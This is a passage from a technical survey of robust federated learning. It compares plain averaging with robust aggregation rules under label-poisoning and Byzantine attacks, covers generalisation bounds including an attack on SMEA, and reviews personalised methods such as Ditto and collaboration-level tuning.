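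A finer comparison varies both how the data are split among clients and the share of the poisoned client's labels that are flipped. The table gives the two-layer network's test accuracy on MNIST, in per cent. Clients differ more when α is smaller.

| α | Labels flipped | Mean | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.5 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
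| 1 | 100% | 94.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 92.7 |
| 0.1 | none | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 94.2 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 89.4 |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
| 0.01 | none | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | 40% | 94.2 | 91.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 | 78.6 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

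At α = 0.01, the mean leads the trimmed mean by 14 points even when no labels are wrong. When all the poisoned client's labels are flipped, the mean drops 9.5 points and the trimmed mean drops 7.5. The mean therefore does better here because robust rules fail on class-split data, not because it resists the attack better.

At α = 0.1 with every label flipped, the mean loses 11 points while FABA and LFighter lose nothing. So even when data are strongly non-IID, the mean can do far worse than a rule that finds the poisoned client. Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when the data are "sufficiently heterogeneous", or when A is comparable to ξ. A server would struggle to check either condition, because it does not know which gradients are honest. The table also reports accuracy without any measure of variation, perhaps from a single run per setting, so gaps of a few tenths of a point are weak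 evidence of a real difference.

### Accidental label noise

Careless labelling usually affects only part of a client's data, so the rows with 40% of labels flipped are more relevant to it than those with 100%. With up to 40% flipped and α at 0.1 or below, the mean had the highest accuracy in every setting. Even with 60% flipped, its accuracy was at most one point lower than with clean labels at the same α.

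Accuracy probably holds up this well because the model fails to learn a digit only when that digit's wrong labels outnumber its correct ones across all clients. One client with many errors rarely causes this unless it holds most of that digit's images.

These tests give only indirect evidence about accidental labeling errors. Every flipped 3 became a 6, whereas human errors tend to be scattered or to fall between classes that look alike. Human errors also tend to occur at many clients. Peng and colleagues count a client as poisoned if any of its labels are wrong, so if every client makes a few mistakes, δ is 1 and no honest clients remain to define the target.

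For softmax regression, a more useful target is the loss on all the clients' data with the correct labels. Each wrong label shifts its example's gradient by √2‖x‖, where x is the example's input. If a fraction q of all labels are wrong and every client holds the same amount of data, the plain mean differs from the correct average gradient by at most √2 · q times the largest ‖x‖. This bound is the same whether every client has 2% of its labels wrong or one client in 50 has mislabelled everything.

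A robust rule helps little against errors that all clients share. If every hospital confuses the same two diagnoses, all the gradients shift in the same direction, so no client stands out. The server would need its own correctly labelled data to detect the error.

### Deliberate flips and arbitrary messages

The bound A also holds for deliberate attacks on labels, but a skilled attacker can get closer to it. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) shows that an attacker who can only change labels, but chooses which ones, can meaningfully degrade a plain average. The same method also worked against the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean.

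*FLToM* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the mimic attack also fits the bounded model. A copy of an honest gradient is at most ξ from the honest mean, so A is at most ξ and the error of plain averaging is at most δξ. This agrees with the MNIST tests by Karimireddy and colleagues, where plain averaging did well against mimicry.

The mean is still vulnerable to a client that departs from the protocol, whether an attacker or a faulty device that sends corrupted numbers. The server receives only the clients' messages, so it cannot confirm that a client computed a gradient at all.

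In softmax regression, the server could impose a bound itself if it knew that no input is longer than R. No genuine gradient would then be longer than √2 · R, even with wrong labels, so the server could shorten every longer message to that length. This would leave honest clients' gradients unchanged and limit the mean's error to 2√2 · δR, whatever the attackers send. But honest clients' gradients usually shrink during training while the limit stays fixed, so a few attackers could still outweigh them late in training. Deep networks have no comparable limit that the server could know in advance.

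### Larger tests and rules for both threats

Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, extend the theory to networks without a server, where each client combines its neighbours' models. The weighted mean's floor depends on the poisoned share of the whole network, while the floor for robust rules depends on the largest poisoned share among any honest client's neighbours, which can be much higher. In one of their networks, only one of ten clients is poisoned, but it supplies a third of what some clients receive. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 in this network, with ten separate classes per client, several robust rules lost a lot of accuracy and the weighted mean did best.

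Their largest test used ResNet-34 on Tiny-ImageNet, with the two shares almost equal, at 1/10 and 1/9. The weighted mean did worse than the robust rules on IID and mildly non-IID data. On strongly non-IID data it came second to RFA, an approximate geometric median. It stayed among the best three rules with up to three poisoned clients out of ten, and with one among 20 or 30. Its advantage on very different clients thus carries over to larger networks, but is weaker than on MNIST.

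An October 2026 test is less favourable to the mean. *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* flipped labels to poison 20% of the labels or clients, and compared the mean with the trimmed mean and with rules that weight clients by trust. At α = 0.1, the mean reached 79.6%, the trimmed mean 89.4% and the trust-based rules 95% to 97%. The mean's results varied by 17 points between runs and the trimmed mean's by 10, so it is uncertain which of the two does better. The trust-based rules' lead is clearer and resembles the lead of FABA and LFighter at the same α in the earlier table.

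Several recent rules are designed to handle both wrong labels and arbitrary messages, but the evidence for them is experimental. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) tested its rule, Horus, on non-IID data against label flipping and five attacks with crafted messages, including ALIE. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of 54 settings and the second highest in the rest. *SRFed* (2026) tested its rule against flipped labels and Gaussian noise. In one comparison with at least 30% of clients malicious, only SRFed's rule and the median kept accuracy above 90%.

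FLToM instead uses a small unlabelled dataset on the server to try to identify the kind of attack before it filters clients. On IID data with 20% of clients malicious, Xiao and colleagues report that FLToM reached 53.4% accuracy under shifted labels, against 50.8% for the plain mean, and 67.8% against 35.5% under ALIE. But when attackers sent random parameters, FLToM reached only 42.4% and the mean 64.5%, so filtering by type of attack can also do worse than plain averaging.

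## Accuracy on unseen data: corrupted messages compared with corrupted data

The error floors in earlier sections concern training loss, the honest clients' average loss on data they already hold. A hospital cares more about how the model does on its next patients. The expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable value by at most the sum of the optimisation error and the generalisation error. The optimisation error is the gap between the model's training loss and the lowest possible training loss. The generalisation error is the gap between the model's expected loss on new data and its training loss.

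Poisoned clients can cause as much optimisation error as Byzantine ones in the worst case, because the attackers in the three-group lower bound never need to send a false gradient. However, Boudou and colleagues (ICML 2026) proved that Byzantine clients can harm generalisation more than poisoned clients can.

### How far one sample can move the model

The main tool is uniform stability. Training is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one sample at any honest client changes the final model's expected loss on any test example by at most ε. The generalisation error is then also at most ε, because a training sample differs from a new one only in that the model has trained on it, and swapping the two changes the expected loss by at most ε.

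Let each honest client hold m samples, and let every sample's loss be convex, L-smooth and C-Lipschitz, which means that its gradient is never longer than C. After T steps of size γ ≤ 1/L with any (f, κ)-robust rule, training is ε-uniformly stable with

ε = 2γC²T · (√κ + 1/((n − f)m)).

Here κ is the stricter version, based on the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

The proof compares each step of the two runs with a step that averages the honest gradients exactly. For convex losses, an exact step on the same data never moves two models further apart. The changed sample adds at most 2γC/((n − f)m) to their distance per step. The aggregation rule's error adds at most γ√κ · C per step in each run, because the covariance matrix of gradients no longer than C has a largest eigenvalue of at most C². Summing these terms over T steps bounds the distance between the models, and multiplying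 by C bounds the difference in loss.

The second term in the bound shrinks as clients collect more data, but √κ does not. With 30 clients, 10 of them Byzantine, and 1,000 samples per client, the second term is 0.00005, while √κ is at least 1. For μ-strongly convex losses, 1/μ replaces γT, so the bound stops growing with the number of steps, but it still includes √κ.

The √κ term also depends on how much honest clients differ. With exact gradients, G can replace one factor of C, which turns √κ · C² into √κ · CG. This makes the term smaller when honest clients have similar data. If they all sample from one distribution, their exact gradients differ only by sampling error, so the term should shrink roughly as 1/√m. Boudou and colleagues regard the replacement as a refinement without new insight, because G can be as large as C in the worst case.

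*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sun and Ling, 2025) also ties the attackers' effect to differences between clients. It studies networks without a server and measures the average rather than the largest effect of replacing a sample. This removes the need for the limit C on gradient length, but the analysis assumes that one model fits the data perfectly.

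### An attack that reacts to a single sample

To show that the √κ term can be real, Boudou and colleagues construct an attack on smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). The server considers every group of n − f clients, computes the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of each group's updates, and averages the updates from the group with the smallest such eigenvalue. When each update is a single number, this is the group with the smallest variance. Given the updates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 with f = 1, SMEA keeps the first four and returns 2.5.

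Allouah and colleagues designed SMEA in 2023 for training with privacy noise, which raises the total variance much more than the largest eigenvalue when models have many parameters. SMEA's κ is of order f/n as long as f stays well below n/2, which gives an optimisation error of the best possible order. But with 30 clients and f = 10, the server has to check about 30 million groups per round.

The attack uses a model with a single parameter θ and the loss zθ for a sample z between −C and C. A client's gradient is then the average of its samples, whatever θ is. For example, suppose 10 of 30 clients are Byzantine. Ten honest clients hold only samples equal to C, and the other ten hold only samples equal to −C, so the honest clients' gradients have mean 0 and variance C².

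The Byzantine clients all send 2C. Together with the ten honest clients that send C, they form a group with a variance of only C²/4, so SMEA selects this group and discards every client that sends −C. SMEA therefore returns 1.5C instead of 0, and after T steps the model is at −1.5γCT.

If one sample at one honest client changes from C to 0, that client's message falls slightly, from C to C(1 − 1/m). The Byzantine clients notice this and send an enormous number instead. SMEA discards their messages and averages the honest ones, so the model ends at γCT/(20m), which is almost 0. Changing one sample out of 20m therefore moves the model by at least 1.5γCT and the loss on some test example by at least 1.5γC²T. The Byzantine clients could double this difference by sending −2C after the change, which would push the model equally far the other way.

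For general n and f, with f between n/3 and n/2, the attackers send

C · (1 + (n − f)/(2√(f(n − 2f)))),

and the loss changes by at least γC²T · (1 + ½√(f/(n − 2f))). This matches the upper bound up to a constant factor as long as f/n stays below some fixed fraction less than one half. If clients compute each gradient from one random sample, the attackers have to wait until the changed sample comes up, so the result also needs T to be at least of order m.

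### Why a poisoned client cannot do this

A poisoned client computes real gradients, so it cannot send a vector longer than C. It also commits to its dataset before training starts, so it cannot change its behaviour when an honest client's sample changes.

SMEA's output can still change substantially when a single sample changes. Suppose ten clients send 0, ten send −C and ten send slightly less than C. SMEA combines the zeros with the third group, which is slightly closer to them, and returns about C/2. If one sample changes from 0 to −C at a client that sends 0, SMEA can combine the zeros with the second group instead. It then returns about −C/2, and the loss on some test example changes by about γC²T in total.

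No poisoning attack can do much more than this. In any round, the groups that SMEA selects in the two runs differ by at most f clients, and each of these contributes a gradient no longer than C. This gives the upper bound

ε = 2γC²T · (f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)),

which holds for any rule that averages n − f gradients, however it selects them. The plain mean has no added term at all under poisoning, because it never switches between groups of clients, though wrong labels still affect its training error.

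Byzantine clients' ability to react to a change in the sample matters even if they cannot send oversized messages. Suppose the server clips every message to length at most C. The ten attackers can make SMEA return C by sending C, then make it return −C by switching to −C when the sample changes. The loss then changes by 2γC²T, still about twice the poisoning limit. Boudou and colleagues suggest clipping as a partial remedy but do not analyse its effect on stability.

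They also suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it computed its gradient from a dataset it had committed to, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client could then corrupt only its data, as a poisoned client does. The proofs would not detect wrong labels, so the server would still need a defence against them.

### How the gap depends on the number of attackers

The table compares the added terms for 30 clients, ignoring constant factors. The last column gives the smallest √κ that any rule can achieve.

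| f | Poisoned clients, f/(n − f) | Byzantine clients, proved lower bound for SMEA | Smallest possible √κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

At f = 10, the term for Byzantine clients is √(10/10) = 1, twice the term for poisoned clients, which is 10/20 = 0.5. As f approaches n/2, the poisoning term stays below 1, while the Byzantine term can grow in proportion to √n.

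When f is below n/3, the strong lower bound no longer applies, because the attackers cannot make SMEA discard half of the honest clients. With f = 6, twelve honest clients send C and twelve send −C. SMEA has to select 24 clients, so a group with all six attackers and all twelve clients at C must also include six at −C. This group has a high variance, so the attackers can send at most about 1.67C before SMEA rejects them. At that value, the output is about 0.67C.

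For this range, Boudou and colleagues prove only a lower bound of order f/(n − 2f), which is within a constant factor of the poisoning term. They conjecture that no attack on SMEA with exact gradients can exceed this order. If so, the √κ bound is loose when attackers are few, and Byzantine clients do more harm than poisoned ones by only a constant factor.

### From stability to generalisation error

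Uniform stability gives only an upper limit on the generalisation error, so a difference in stability need not mean a difference on new data. Boudou and colleagues therefore construct a case where the two are proportional. Every honest client holds one sample (m = 1), and all of these samples are fixed except one, which is 0 or −C with equal probability. The generalisation error is then exactly 1/(4(n − f)) times the largest change in loss that this sample can cause. It follows that, for f ≥ n/3, some Byzantine attack causes a generalisation error greater than that of any poisoning attack by a factor of order

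(n − f)/√(f(n − 2f)),

which is 2 at f = n/3.

They computed the errors in such a case for 15 clients, with five steps, γ = C = 1 and f from 1 to 7. The Byzantine clients observed the variable sample and sent the most extreme value that SMEA would still select, in whichever direction did more harm. Under the worst poisoning attack, the error was close to the theoretical limit, which rises from 0.026 with one poisoned client to 0.31 with seven. The Byzantine attack caused a substantially larger error for every f, including those below n/3. This confirms that the gap exists when there are few attackers, at least in a one-parameter problem, but it does not confirm that its order is larger.

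The factor 1/(4(n − f)) is 1/80 for 30 clients and 10 attackers, so the generalisation error in this example is far smaller than one would expect from the stability figures. Uniform stability depends on the most influential sample, while the generalisation error averages over all samples. An attack that reacts to a single sample therefore does less harm as the number of samples grows.

Ye and Ling (2024), in *Generalization Error Matters in Decentralized Learning Under Byzantine Attacks*, earlier derived stability bounds for networks without a server. These bounds also contain terms that do not shrink with more data, and Ye and Ling conclude that the generalisation error cannot vanish even with unlimited samples. An upper bound cannot establish this, and the linear loss above is a counterexample. Its generalisation error is θ times the difference between the expected and actual averages of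 the honest samples. That difference shrinks as 1/√((n − f)m), and the robust rule limits how large θ can become in T steps, so the error vanishes with more data. It also vanishes for other C-Lipschitz losses if the number of parameters is fixed and training keeps them within a bounded region. Stability bounds are more useful when the model has many parameters and the clients have little data.

Ye and Ling also measured the difference between test and training loss on IID data, with ten clients, two of them Byzantine. They trained softmax regression on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The difference was larger under attack, and of the attacks, sign-flipping harmed ResNet-18 the most. The results show that attacks affect generalisation, but they don't show whether Byzantine clients are worse than poisoned ones, because Ye and Ling did not test clients with wrong labels.

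Boudou and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which crafted messages reduced test accuracy more than flipped labels or mimicry did. Their theory is one possible explanation, but test accuracy reflects both training error and the gap between training and test error, so the crafted messages may just have interfered more with training.

### Non-convex losses

For non-convex losses, Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds. These cover training in which each client computes its gradient from one random sample per step, the step size in round t is at most c/(Lt), and every loss lies between 0 and M. The stability is then at most

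2 · (2C²/L)^(1/(c+1)) · (a + 1/((n − f)m))^(1/(c+1)) · (MT/m)^(c/(c+1)),

where a is √κ for Byzantine clients and f/(n − f) for poisoned clients under SMEA. The proof relies on the two runs being identical until the changed sample first comes up, so it does not extend to exact gradients, which use every sample in every step.

With c = 1, plenty of data and 10 attackers among 30 clients, the Byzantine bound is at least 1.4 times the poisoning bound. But comparing upper bounds does not show that the actual errors differ, since the Byzantine bound may be loose. The last factor contains T/m, the average number of passes over each client's data, so collecting more data while training for the same number of passes does not bring the bound to zero.

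### When privacy noise hides the sample

The attack works only if the Byzantine clients can tell whether the sample has changed. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, examine what happens when honest clients add Gaussian noise to their gradients for privacy. With a little noise, the attackers can still detect the change by watching many rounds. The noise also spreads out the honest messages, which lets the attackers send more extreme values without SMEA rejecting them. If s is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate and d is the number of parameters, the noise adds a term to the bracket in the convex bound of order

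√κ · (s/C) · √(1 + d/(n − f)).

With enough noise, the attackers can no longer detect the sample, and the generalisation error falls towards zero. This change occurs when s is of order C√T/m. However, a model with low generalisation error can still be poor. Ye and Ling point out that random guessing generalises perfectly because it is equally bad on training data and unseen data, and that strong privacy noise similarly increases the optimisation error.

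In tests with seven clients, 200 samples each and one attacker, the generalisation error first rose and then fell as the noise increased. This pattern held for logistic regression on synthetic data and MNIST, and broadly for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. On the synthetic data, generalisation was worse when clients' data differed more, and the attack became markedly more harmful with three attackers, the only number tested above n/3. Boudou and colleagues note that practical privacy settings usually fall in the range where more noise makes generalisation worse.

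## Personal models for each client when some clients are adversarial

A shared model can serve an unusual client badly even when the server computes the honest average exactly. Suppose nine honest clients have the loss ½θ² and a tenth has the loss ½(θ − 10)². The honest average loss is lowest at θ = 1, which is 9 away from the tenth client's optimum. If two attackers join and the server switches to the median, training settles at θ = 0 whatever the attackers send, which is 10 away from that optimum. Global models perform poorly on minority classes in the same way, and the error floor that attackers can cause adds to this bias.

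### The collaboration level λ

Personalised federated learning gives each client its own model. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, let client i minimise a mixture of its own loss and the honest average loss:

(1 − λ) · ℒᵢ(θ) + λ · ℒ(θ).

The collaboration level λ runs from 0, where the client trains alone, to 1, where it wants the same model as everyone else.

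In Allouah and colleagues' algorithm, each client sends its current model to all the others, which return their gradients at that model. The client combines these with its own gradient gᵢ using a robust rule, giving R, and then steps against (1 − λ)gᵢ + λR. Because every client runs its own federated training, 20 clients send 380 gradients per round instead of 20. Allouah and colleagues concede that this is inefficient and use the algorithm mainly to study how much collaboration can help.

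### Estimating a mean among 600 clients

In their simplest case, client i wants the mean θᵢ\* of its own data distribution. It has m samples with variance σ², averages them to get ŷᵢ, and estimates θᵢ\* as

(1 − λ) · ŷᵢ + λ · F(ŷ₁, …, ŷₙ).

Let Dᵢ be the distance from θᵢ\* to the average of the honest clients' true means, let V be the average of Dᵢ² over the honest clients, and let s = (1 − 1/(n − f)) · σ²/m. For any (f, κ)-robust rule, the expected squared error is at most

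3 · [σ²/m − 2λs + λ²((1 + κ)s + Dᵢ² + κV)].

This bound is lowest at

λ\* = s / ((1 + κ)s + Dᵢ² + κV).

The numerator s is essentially the noise in the client's own average, so a client with noisier data should collaborate more. The noise appears again in the denominator, multiplied by 1 + κ, because it also spreads out the honest messages, which makes malicious ones harder to detect. The term Dᵢ² is the bias from using other clients' data when their means differ, and κV is the extra error that attackers can cause by exploiting real differences between honest clients.

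Take n = 600, m = 20 and σ = 15, so σ²/m is 11.25. The clients' true means come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_h = 2, so V and a typical Dᵢ² are both about 4. With no attackers, λ\* = 11.23/(11.23 + 4), or about 0.74. With f = 100 and the smallest possible κ, 100/400 = 0.25, it is

λ\* = 11.23/(1.25 · 11.23 + 4 + 0.25 · 4) ≈ 0.59.

When Dᵢ² = V, the formula simplifies to s/(s + V) divided by 1 + κ, so these attackers reduce the best λ by a fifth.

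The table compares typical and unusual clients. The errors are exact expected squared errors without attackers, when the server can use the plain mean.

| Dᵢ² | Best λ, no attackers | Best λ, 100 attackers | Error alone (λ = 0) | Error with full collaboration (λ = 1) | Error at the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 11.25 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 11.25 | 4.02 | 2.97 |
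| 36 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 11.25 | 36.02 | 8.58 |

For the client in the last row, the exact average over honest clients is more than three times worse than an estimate from its own 20 samples. Attackers barely change its best λ, because it should already rely mostly on its own data. They do the most harm to a client at the centre of the group.

The formula minimises an upper bound on the error, and the error itself may be lowest at a different λ. For a typical client with 100 attackers, the bound at λ = 0.59 is 13.9, which is higher than the 11.25 the client gets alone. The bound is this high because its factor of 3 allows for correlation between parts of the error that are in fact uncorrelated. Treating them as uncorrelated lowers the bound to 8.8, so partial collaboration provably helps here. The same calculation gives 15.7 at λ = 1.

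The answer also depends heavily on κ, and no known rule attains κ = 0.25. λ\* falls to 0.44 with the proved bound of 0.67 for the self-tuning clipping rule, and to 0.26 with the proved bound of 1.9 for the trimmed mean.

Allouah and colleagues simulated this problem using nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean, against attackers that flipped signs. With the ideal κ, the formula's predictions followed the same trends as the best λ they measured. When clients had nearly the same mean, the best λ was close to 1. With 150 attackers, a well-chosen λ halved the error compared with working alone. As they made the data noisier, the best λ rose but never reached 1, in line with the formula's limit of 1/(1 + κ).

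### Classification, and when local training wins

Their main theorem covers binary classification. It assumes that every honest client's loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex, that the uniform bound G holds, and that the loss on any example lies between 0 and 1. The model's parameters must stay in a bounded convex set, and each mixed loss must reach its minimum in the interior of that set. The class of models must also have a finite pseudo-dimension p, a measure of its flexibility.

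Let Φᵢ bound how much the expected loss of any model can differ between client i's data and the honest clients' pooled data. After long training, with probability at least 1 − δ, the client's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable value by at most

5Lλ²κG²/μ² + 2λΦᵢ + 4β · √((1 − λ + λ/(n − f))²/m + λ²/(m(n − f))),

where β = √(p · log(em/p)) + √(log(1/δ)). The first term is the damage from attackers, and the second is the cost of learning from other clients' distributions. The last is sampling error, which falls from 4β/√m for a client alone to roughly 4β/√(m(n − f)) at λ = 1.

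With many clients, the bound is lowest near

λ\* ≈ (2β/√m − Φᵢ) · μ²/(5LκG²),

cut off at 0 and 1. Local training is therefore best when Φᵢ is larger than 2β/√m, meaning that other clients' data differ too much to make up for the client's own shortage of data. A simple model or a large local dataset makes this more likely.

Attackers alone never reduce the best λ in this bound to 0, because their damage grows as λ², while the benefit of collaboration grows as λ when λ is small. They can still make full collaboration worse than none, in which case a client that has to choose between the two should train alone.

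The bound's shape is much more informative than its size. For p = 10, m = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the sampling term at λ = 0 is already 1.2, although the loss cannot exceed 1.

The MNIST experiments used a convolutional network, which the theorem does not cover. Up to nine of the 20 clients were attackers that flipped signs, and each client's test images had the same class mix as its training images. When clients had little data and three or six were attackers, accuracy was highest at a λ strictly between 0 and 1. With nine attackers, full collaboration had accuracy below 50%. In a similar test of logistic regression on a dataset of phishing websites, it took a smaller fraction of attackers for local training to outperform full collaboration when clients had more data.

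### Ditto and fairness between clients

The idea that personal models could protect against attackers is older. Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*, train a shared model w in the usual way and give client i the personal model v that minimises

ℒᵢ(v) + (ν/2) · ‖v − w‖².

At ν = 0 the client trains alone, and as ν grows its model approaches w. For the mean-estimation loss ½‖v − ŷᵢ‖², the solution is (ŷᵢ + νw)/(1 + ν), so ν corresponds to a collaboration level of λ = ν/(1 + ν). Ditto has much less overhead than the method of Allouah and colleagues, because clients train their personal models locally and send nothing extra.

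Li and colleagues call a model fairer if its performance varies less across honest clients. They argue that fairness and robustness compete when all clients share one model. Fairness methods give more weight to clients with high losses, and poisoned clients are often among them. Robust rules discard unusual updates, which may come from honest clients with rare data. Personal models ease this conflict because each client can depart from the shared model where that model fits it badly, whether because of an attack or a difference in data.

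The experiments tested three attacks: wrong labels (flipped or random), random Gaussian model parameters, and model replacement, in which attackers scale up their updates until they dominate the average. The table shows mean accuracy over honest clients in per cent, with the standard deviation across clients in brackets. TERM is a fairness method that gives more weight to high losses. Fashion MNIST has images of clothing, and FEMNIST has handwritten characters grouped by writer.

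| Dataset and method | No attack | 20% wrong labels | 80% wrong labels | 20% model replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST, shared model | 91.1 (8) | 89.7 (8) | 75.3 (13) | 55.1 (13) |
| Fashion MNIST, local training | 87.6 (10) | 87.4 (10) | 87.9 (10) | 87.4 (10) |
| Fashion MNIST, TERM | 90.9 (7) | 75.1 (12) | 54.7 (11) | 60.1 (12) |
| Fashion MNIST, Ditto | 94.3 (6) | 94.4 (7) | 90.7 (10) | 90.2 (9) |
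| FEMNIST, shared model | 80.4 (11) | 77.3 (11) | 57.4 (15) | 31.4 (13) |
| FEMNIST, local training | 62.8 (15) | 62.0 (14) | 60.7 (14) | 62.0 (14) |
| FEMNIST, TERM | 80.9 (11) | 63.6 (15) | 47.8 (12) | 29.9 (11) |
| FEMNIST, Ditto | 83.4 (9) | 80.2 (10) | 67.2 (13) | 61.3 (13) |

TERM's results support the argument. With 20% of Fashion MNIST clients poisoned, it loses about 16 points, while the ordinary shared model loses 1.4.

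Averaged over all datasets and attacks, Ditto was about 6 points more accurate than the strongest robust baseline. The baselines, which included the median, Krum, MultiKrum and gradient clipping, had to serve every client with one model. Part of Ditto's gain probably comes from giving each client its own model, since Ditto also beats the shared model by about 3 points when every client is honest.

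Most of these tests used plain averaging to train Ditto's shared model, and a robust rule can improve the results further. On FEMNIST with 10% model replacement, adding clipping raised Ditto's accuracy from 69.5% to 81.3%, but under 80% wrong labels it lowered accuracy from 66.9% to 64.5%. Training the personal models alongside the shared one worked better than fine-tuning them at the end. Li and colleagues suggest that this lets clients learn from the shared model before attackers have fully corrupted it.

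Their theory covers mean estimation and a class of linear regression problems. Honest clients' true values have variance τ² around a common centre, and the attackers' values come from a wider normal distribution around the same centre, with variance τₐ². With the right penalty, Ditto gives the most accurate estimate that any method could achieve in this model, and also the fairest among Ditto's solutions. For mean estimation, the penalty is

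ν\* = (σ²/m) · n/(nτ² + (f/(n − 1)) · (τₐ² − τ²)).

For 600 clients with the earlier values and no attackers, this gives λ = 0.74, the same as the formula of Allouah and colleagues. With 100 attackers whose values have a standard deviation of 20, ten times that of the honest clients, λ falls only to 0.73. These attackers have little effect because their values scatter evenly around the right answer and cancel out in the average. This analysis does not cover colluding attackers, who would all push the average in the same direction.

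### Choosing λ without knowing the attackers

A client can estimate σ² from its own samples, but λ\* also depends on κ, f, V and Dᵢ. The client has only a robust estimate of the honest average, which attackers can influence, and its own average is noisy. In the example with 600 clients, that noise has variance 11.25, while the squared distance the client needs to measure is about 4. The formula for Ditto's best penalty has the same problem, because it requires τ² and the number and strength of the attackers.

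Li and colleagues had each client pick ν from three candidates by testing them on held-out local data. They assumed clients could tell whether an attack was strong, and used smaller candidates if it was. Clients with fewer than four held-out samples used a fixed ν.

A client can use held-out data to get a guarantee without knowing κ, f or any distance. It trains one model for each of H values of λ and keeps the one with the lowest average loss on v unused samples. If losses lie between 0 and 1, a standard concentration argument shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen model's expected loss is within √(2 · log(2H/δ)/v) of the best candidate's. For 11 candidates and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.11 with 1,000 held-out samples and 0.35 with 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest for clients with little data, which have the most to gain from collaborating. Training 11 models per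 client also multiplies the amount of communication, which is already high.

For mean estimation, a method from statistics does better. Duan and Wang (2022), in *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning*, choose all the clients' estimates θᵢ and a common centre c together, by minimising

Σ [½(θᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + ν · |θᵢ − c|].

This method penalizes the distance between each client's estimate and a shared centre, whereas Ditto penalizes the squared distance. As a result, each estimate moves from the client's own average towards the centre by at most ν. With ν = 2 and a centre of 4, a client whose average is 5 gets an estimate of 4, and a client whose average is 10 gets an estimate of 8. Similar clients therefore pool their data, while unusual clients keep estimates close to their own averages. The centre is a Huber estimate of the clients' averages, so a few attackers cannot move it far.

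The guarantee uses ν = 6σ · √(2(log n + t)/m), where t sets the confidence level, so the method needs neither f nor the distances between clients. If the honest clients' true means lie within a distance r of a common point and their data are Gaussian, each client's squared error is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

σ²/(nm) + min(r², σ²/m) + (f/n)² · σ²/m.

Up to a constant factor, this is at least as good as the bound of Allouah and colleagues at its best λ, with r² in place of V. An honest client outside the main group has an error at most a logarithmic factor larger than it would get alone. Duan and Wang prove that no method, even one that knows r and the fraction of outliers, can improve on their method's average error over all clients by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

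So when estimating a Gaussian mean, a method can provably match the best λ without that knowledge, up to these factors. The factors matter in practice, because for 600 clients with the earlier values and t = 2, the prescribed ν is about 82, and even a client whose true mean is 50 away from everyone else's would merge with the group. Duan and Wang leave the constant as a single number to tune. They also show that a client cannot usefully compute the error bound from the data, so its error may be close to the best without the client being able to tell.

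They extend the method to other losses, but their guarantee for linear regression deteriorates when a client's inputs barely vary in some direction. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (Kim, 2026) avoids this by penalising differences between the client's and the centre's predictions on the client's own inputs, rather than between their parameters. If the clients' inputs have reasonably similar second moments, the method benefits from collaboration, and it can be run without specifying the fraction of outliers or how similar the clients are. Otherwise, its prediction error is still of the same order as that of local training, up to logarithmic factors. *Learning from Similar Linear Representations* (Tian, 2023) proves a similar fallback guarantee for clients whose linear models nearly share a low-dimensional structure.

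These methods work on fixed datasets, some of which may be corrupt. No one appears to have proved a comparable result, beyond what held-out data can provide, for models that clients train over many rounds while Byzantine clients send arbitrary messages.

### Clusters of similar clients

Clustering replaces the single level λ with a choice of partners, so a client collaborates fully with similar clients and ignores the rest. Choosing partners reliably is hard even when every client is honest. Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, give an example with two clients whose losses are (θ + 0.5)² and (θ − 0.5)². A common method keeps one model per cluster and assigns each client to the model with the lower loss. If the two models start at −1.5 and 0, both clients choose the one at 0. Their gradients there are 1 and −1, which cancel, so neither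 model moves and the clients keep sharing one model.

*EBS-CFL* (2025) makes this kind of clustering robust to Byzantine clients, but its convergence theorem requires each model to start much closer to its own cluster's optimum than to any other cluster's.

Werner and colleagues cluster gradients instead. As in the method of Allouah and colleagues, the other clients send gradients for client i's model. The client combines them with the same update as the truncated-quadratic rule, which ignores gradients beyond a given radius. If each gradient has noise of variance σ², client i's cluster has nᵢ members, and cluster means are at least S apart, the squared error is of order

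σ²/nᵢ + σ³/S + (f/n) · σS.

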